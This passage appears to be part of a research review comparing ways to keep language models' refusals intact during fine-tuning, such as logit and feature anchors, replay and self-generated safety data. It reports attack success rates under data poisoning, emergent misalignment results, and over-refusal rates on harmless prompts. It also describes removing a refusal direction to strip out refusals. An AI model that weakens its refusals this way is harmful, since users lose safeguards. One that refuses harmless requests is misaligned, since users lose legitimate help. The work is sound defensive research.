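The weak penalty fits the results best, because it is the only one of these explanations that accounts for both why changing λ made little difference and why learning wasn't hindered. A fair test would increase the strength of LDIFS until it began to slow learning, then compare it with KL at settings where both models learn the same amount.

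### Combinations that neither study tested

The table combines results from the two studies. The refusal column shows the ASR of Llama 2 7B after math training, and the other column shows broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B after legal training, except where noted.

| Method | Refusals lost | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% clean, 76.7% at 10% poison | 25.3% |
| EWC | 44.8% clean | Not tested |
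| Final hidden state, downstream data | 2.7% clean, 55.6% at 20% poison | Not tested |
| Every fifth layer, downstream data (LDIFS) | Not tested | 26.8% |
| Output KL, downstream data | Not tested | 2.2% |
| Logits on stored safety examples (DER) | 0.5% clean, 3.5% at 20% poison | Not tested |
| Gradient check on stored safety examples (A-GEM) | 0.9% clean, 16.6% at 10% poison | Not tested |
| Lisa | 0% clean, 1.8% at 10% poison | Not tested |
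| Good examples mixed in | 5.8% at 10% poison | 2.3%, or 0.8% if selected |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% at 10% poison | 19.7% |
| Persona-vector steering | Not tested | 1.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | Not tested | 4.5%, down from 40.8% (32B model) |

Only Safe LoRA and mixing in good examples appear in both columns, and each method did about as well in one column as in the other. Safe LoRA gave partial protection, and mixing in 5% good examples gave much more, though the first study used safety data for these examples and the second used ordinary requests. The most obvious gap is that DER appears in only one column. It was the most reliable method for refusals, but its stored examples were harmful requests, and anchoring the model on those might not stop it from giving bad advice about money or health.

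Output KL's success against emergent misalignment may not carry over to refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports that Llama 3.1's average attack success rate over a series of fine-tuning tasks was 44.2% with plain training, 43.6% with a KL penalty and 40.2% with EWC. Leaving out the training examples with the largest gradients lowered it to 18.3%.

An output anchor and a feature anchor can also work together. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five domains in turn, including safety, and used KL on prompts from earlier domains to limit forgetting. When each earlier domain got little replay, adding a penalty on hidden states raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by about one point.

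## Do anchors need safety examples to work?

In the side-by-side tests, dark experience replay (DER), which anchors the model's logits on stored safety examples, protected refusals most reliably. But one feature anchor did nearly as well using harmless math data and no safety examples. This is puzzling because a penalty computed on math problems doesn't measure how the model treats a request for malware. It also matters in practice because developers rarely publish their safety data, even when they publish a model's weights.

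### When closeness carries over

For a small weight change δ, the refusal score on a harmful request changes by about gᵀδ, where g is the gradient of that score. A feature anchor on math problems penalizes ‖Jδ‖², where J contains the derivatives of the hidden states on those problems. Suppose g is a weighted sum of the rows of J, with the weights in a vector c. Then

gᵀδ = cᵀJδ, so |gᵀδ| ≤ ‖c‖ × ‖Jδ‖

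Keeping the hidden states fixed on math problems therefore limits how far the refusal score can move. The limit is tight when ‖c‖ is small, which happens when math problems and harmful requests rely on much the same computation. If part of g lies outside the row space of J, fine-tuning can move the weights along that part and weaken the refusal without changing the hidden states on math problems.

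But training may never change the weights that the anchor leaves unconstrained. Suppose the hidden state on math problems depends only on a weight θ₁, while the refusal score is θ₁ + θ₂. An anchor on math problems constrains only θ₁. Training on math also changes only θ₁, because the loss gradient reaches the weights only through the hidden states on those problems. The argument requires a frozen unembedding matrix, as is usual under LoRA. It may largely explain why an anchor without safety examples can work on harmless data.

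The optimizer can weaken this protection. Suppose θ₂ does affect the math problems, but only a tenth as strongly as θ₁. Plain gradient descent would move θ₂ a tenth as far as θ₁, but AdamW rescales each weight's gradient, so it would at first move both about equally. A change in θ₂ weakens refusals as much as the same change in θ₁, but on its own it adds only a hundredth as much to the penalty.

A task may also need to change the same weights that refusals depend on. An anchor on the task data can then protect refusals only by keeping the model from learning the task. A test of LDIFS, the feature anchor from the image experiments, seems to show this. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) safety-trained three base models and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, 90% math problems and 10% harmful requests with compliant answers. Each cell gives the harmful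 score, then math accuracy.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.5% / 41.2% | 26.1% / 56.8% | 11.3% / 60.0% |
| LDIFS | 4.1% / 16.7% | 2.9% / 36.2% | 9.3% / 63.9% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 6.6% / 42.5% | 9.1% / 58.7% | 6.9% / 60.1% |

LDIFS made Llama and Gemma much safer, but they learned far less math. Llama's accuracy was barely above the 14.2% that the base model scored before fine-tuning. Qwen2 learned the math well under LDIFS but got little protection. Mixing in safety examples improved safety on all three models without reducing accuracy. However, the fine-tuning data was poisoned, so the test doesn't show what happens with harmless data. When Ham and colleagues used only math problems, plain fine-tuning gave Llama a harmful score of just 2.2%, so an anchor would have had little harm to prevent.

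### The same 500 examples, used in different ways

A store of safety examples can help in two ways. The developer can train the model on the written answers or use the examples as anchor prompts. In October 2026, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two by keeping the examples fixed and switching two terms of the training objective on and off:

total loss = task loss + β × loss on the supplied answers + α × squared change in logits

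Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the method, and the version with only α set to 1 is DER. Each of the three tasks had 5,000 examples, so the 500 safety examples made up 9% of each training pass. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored a harmful request only if the original model refused it, and a harmless one only if the original model answered it. The supplied answers came from a public dataset, WildJailbreak, rather than from the model.

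Adding safety examples also changes how the data is batched and raised the number of updates per task from 936 to 1,032. Another control therefore kept the safety examples in the batches but excluded their loss. Its average attack success rate (ASR) was within 3.3 points of plain fine-tuning, so the effects below come from the loss terms.

Without protection, safety got worse in all six possible task orders. The average ASR rose from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama-3-8B. The order mattered a lot. Llama's ASR rose only to 10.4% when science questions came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last.

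Training on the supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful answers, while the logit anchor kept both models close to their original ASRs. The next table shows how often the models refused harmless requests that look dangerous, averaged over three of the orders. The requests come from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, and the second set is harder.

| Training | Mistral: XSTest | Mistral: OR-Bench-Hard | Llama: XSTest | Llama: OR-Bench-Hard |
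|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 4.8% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.8% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 28.0% | 66.4% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Logit anchor | 7.9% | 18.1% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 17.3% | 60.5% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

The logit anchor preserved the models' existing behavior, including its faults. Llama still refused three quarters of the harder harmless requests, and Mistral still answered many harmful ones. Training on the supplied answers instead made both models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The task scores did not reflect these differences. Mistral's code scores, for example, ranged only from 53.2 to 54.1 across the four versions.

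The two terms also partly cancel each other. Adding the supplied answers lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points without the anchor but by only 39.6 points with it. This makes sense because the anchor resists any change from the original model, including improvements.

A developer can reduce over-refusal by storing more harmless requests. In the two task orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried on Mistral with both terms on, an even split of harmful and harmless examples lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 to 15 points and raised the ASR by 1 to 6. To teach models to refuse harmful political requests, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains on refusals for harmful prompts and applies output KL on harmless ones. Given the results above, this division seems sensible, since the refusals change behavior where change is wanted and the anchor limits change elsewhere.

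### Does replay preserve refusals or rebuild them?

The geometric measurements suggest that the model's refusals often no longer depend on the same internal features, as they should if the supplied answers merely reactivated its earlier safety training. The measurements cover one refusal direction at one layer, so they can't show whether the hidden states as a whole stayed in place.

The logit anchor kept the direction almost unchanged, as the earlier comparison of cosines showed. It also preserved the distance between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. On Mistral, that distance was 2.89 originally, 2.92 with the anchor, 2.44 after training on the supplied answers and 2.08 after plain fine-tuning.

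Removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals in the Llama model trained with the anchor, about the same as in the original model, but only 6% in the one trained on the supplied answers. In the latter, removal eliminated only 3% after the first of the three tasks, so the refusals had already stopped depending on this direction. With both terms, removal eliminated 61% after the first task and 54% after the third. In a smaller check on Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 59% with the anchor and 15% with the supplied answers. The gap was narrower on Mistral, at 32% and 19%, partly because removing the direction had eliminated only 42% of the original model's refusals.

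So the logit anchor mostly keeps the old mechanism, while training on written refusals seems to build another. Mistral's behavior also suggests this. It already refused the stored requests, yet after training on refusals of them, it answered almost no harmful requests. It must have learned to refuse many requests that it used to answer, including many harmless ones. This amounts to more safety training, with a new boundary between what the model answers and refuses. The study tested only fixed requests and no attacks optimized against the model, so it is unknown whether the new refusals are easier to break.

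### A model that writes its own safety data

The experiments with DER assume that the developer has suitable safety examples. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) get these examples from the model itself. They tell the model that it has refused a request about some topic, such as theft, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the start of its reply, up to an opening quotation mark, so the model continues by inventing a request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics.

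Three filters then clean up the roughly 19,500 requests. The first uses a small language model to score how predictable each request is, and drops the most predictable 5% and the least predictable 5%. The others remove near-duplicates and off-topic requests. The model answers the remaining requests, and WildGuard, the guard model, flags unsafe answers, which are usually under 10% of the total. For each unsafe answer, Fang and colleagues show the model the request again, with a note that it is harmful and should be refused, and keep the new answer. If there are enough of these difficult cases, they make up half of the final safety data. The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

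Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on four test sets. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, and the team had removed answers labeled unsafe from both.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
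| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

The BeaverTails column shows that poor safety data can be much worse than none. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data is public. Mixing that data in gave 0.6%, about the same as GR-SAP. Task accuracy usually fell by less than a point, but Mistral lost four points on medical questions.

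Nearly all the improvement on Llama came from the rewritten refusals. With the model's own unfiltered requests and answers, the harmful score was 5.9%, barely below the 6.3% without safety data. Filtering the requests left it at 6.0%, and also removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%. Replacing the unsafe answers with refusals, rather than removing them, lowered it to 0.6%.

Replay's similarity to anchoring helps explain this. Because cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by a constant, training a model on its own earlier answers is a rough version of output KL, estimated from one sampled answer per request. Like other anchors, replay can at best keep the model as it was, which for Llama meant a score of 3.7%. Training on the rewritten refusals teaches new behavior, so it can make the model safer than it was originally. This agrees with the factorial study, in which anchoring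 preserved the model's behavior and training on written refusals changed it.

The 0.6% calls for caution because WildGuard both selects the answers to replace and scores the final model, which favors the method. Fang and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal. Llama had answered a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, which WildGuard could therefore flag, though many people would want a model to help with that. More safety data isn't always better. When Fang and colleagues raised its share from 10% to 30% on math data, Llama's harmful score on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.9% to 8.1%.

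### A teacher that also filters

Ham and colleagues used LDIFS only as a baseline. Their own method starts from the base model, which has had no safety training, and fine-tunes it on the user's task and on safety at the same time. A separate safety-trained teacher model guides the training. They argue that a safety-trained model is a worse starting point for learning a new task.

The teacher learns from 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. An extra loss pushes its hidden states to point along the refusal direction for harmful requests and in the opposite direction for harmless ones. The refusal direction changes as the teacher learns, so Ham and colleagues re-estimate it at regular intervals.

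During fine-tuning, the method uses the teacher to compare each user prompt with the refusal direction and discards prompts that are too similar. The teacher also provides soft labels, which are its next-token probabilities on the safety examples, and a KL penalty trains the base model to match them. The method uses as many safety examples as user examples, far more than the 5 to 10% in most other studies.

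An ablation on Llama 3 8B, with 10% poisoned math data, tests the two roles separately. All four versions use the same safety examples, and the versions without soft labels train on the written answers instead.

| Version | Harmful score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 2.0% | 47.9% |
| Soft labels | 2.2% | 46.2% |
| Written answers and filtering | 0.6% | 46.5% |
| Soft labels and filtering | 0.5% | 49.0% |

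Filtering improved safety, while soft labels made almost no difference. The differences are small given that the harmful score varied by half a point or more between repeated runs in this setting. Stronger evidence for filtering comes from half-poisoned data, where removing harmful prompts with a fine-tuned Llama Guard lowered the harmful score of plain fine-tuning from 71.3% to 1.5%, with no anchor or replay. Filtering can also discard useful data. The teacher wrongly rejected 2.3% of math problems but 23% of the general instructions in AlpacaEval.

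In the factorial study, matching stored logits and training on written answers had very different effects. Here they did not, probably because the base model has no refusals to preserve. A model can learn refusals by matching a teacher that already refuses, whereas matching its own earlier outputs helps it avoid change.

The method was less effective on published safety-trained models, which most developers start from. When Ham and colleagues used such models as both the teacher and the starting point, Llama 3's harmful score fell from 18.7% before fine-tuning to 13.9% after, and Qwen2's fell from 22.8% to 20.6%. They attribute the smaller effect to the published models being worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

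### Data, computing and over-refusal

Plain replay, DER and a feature anchor on safety prompts require different things from the developer. The over-refusal figures below are for XSTest in the factorial study, where both original models refused 4.8% of safe prompts. The storage figure for DER assumes 500 answers of 200 tokens each and Llama 3's vocabulary size.

| Method | Safety data needed | Storage | Extra training | Over-refusal |
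|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | Requests with good written answers | About a megabyte of text | 10% more updates | 25–28% |
| DER | Requests with answers, and the reference model's logits | About 26 GB | 10% more updates | 4.5–8% |
| Feature anchor (SBR) | One to eight harmful requests, no answers | 64 KB or less | 7% more computing | Not measured |

Rerunning the reference model during training would avoid the storage that DER needs. Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) needs by far the least data. Lu and colleagues found that a single harmful request was enough in their tests. RefusalGuard, from Asif and Amiri, fits none of these categories because it needs harmful requests only to find the refusal directions.

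SBR needs few resources, but like all anchors, it wouldn't be expected to make a model much safer than the original, because it preserves the original's hidden states. When *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* compared SBR with SafeHold, SBR's average ASR was at least 24 points higher, which puts it at 47% or more. The original models had already answered about half of these requests.

### Separating the anchor from the prompts

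No study fully separates the anchor's contribution from that of the safety prompts. The factorial study comes closest. It shows that a logit anchor and written refusals have different effects when applied to the same examples, but it never computes the anchor on other prompts. SafeHold's ablation doesn't test other prompts either, because all its versions use the same eight harmful requests. When Du and colleagues combined their refusal-direction penalty with added safety samples, both parts helped on Llama 2. But the samples also gave the penalty new prompts to act on, so the gain from the combination could come from training on the samples or from applying the penalty to them.

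The comparison between DER and the feature anchor on math problems doesn't answer the question either, because the two methods differ in both the prompts they use and the quantity they hold in place. Outside safety, the choice of prompts did matter. In a translation experiment by Scholz and colleagues, EWC preserved general ability much better when they estimated parameter importance on general instructions than on examples of translation control.

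The missing control would use one penalty and change only the prompts it is computed on. A developer would fine-tune the same model on the same harmless data several times, computing the anchor on the downstream examples, on ordinary instructions unrelated to the task, or on harmful requests. A fourth set, of harmless requests that look dangerous, would show whether the prompts have to be harmful or only close to the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers. Each set should contain the same number of tokens, and the developer should set the penalty's strength so that all the models learn the task equally well. The developer should also run every version with and without training on written refusals, and test for over-refusal as well as responses to harmful requests unlike those used for the anchor.

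If anchoring on ordinary instructions protected refusals as well as anchoring on harmful requests did, the protection would come from the anchor itself, and developers could do without safety data. If only harmful requests worked, the choice of prompts would matter more than the choice between hidden states and logits. Much of this experiment would be easy to run because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have published their code. A first step would be to rerun the logit anchor with 500 ordinary instructions in place of their 500 safety examples.
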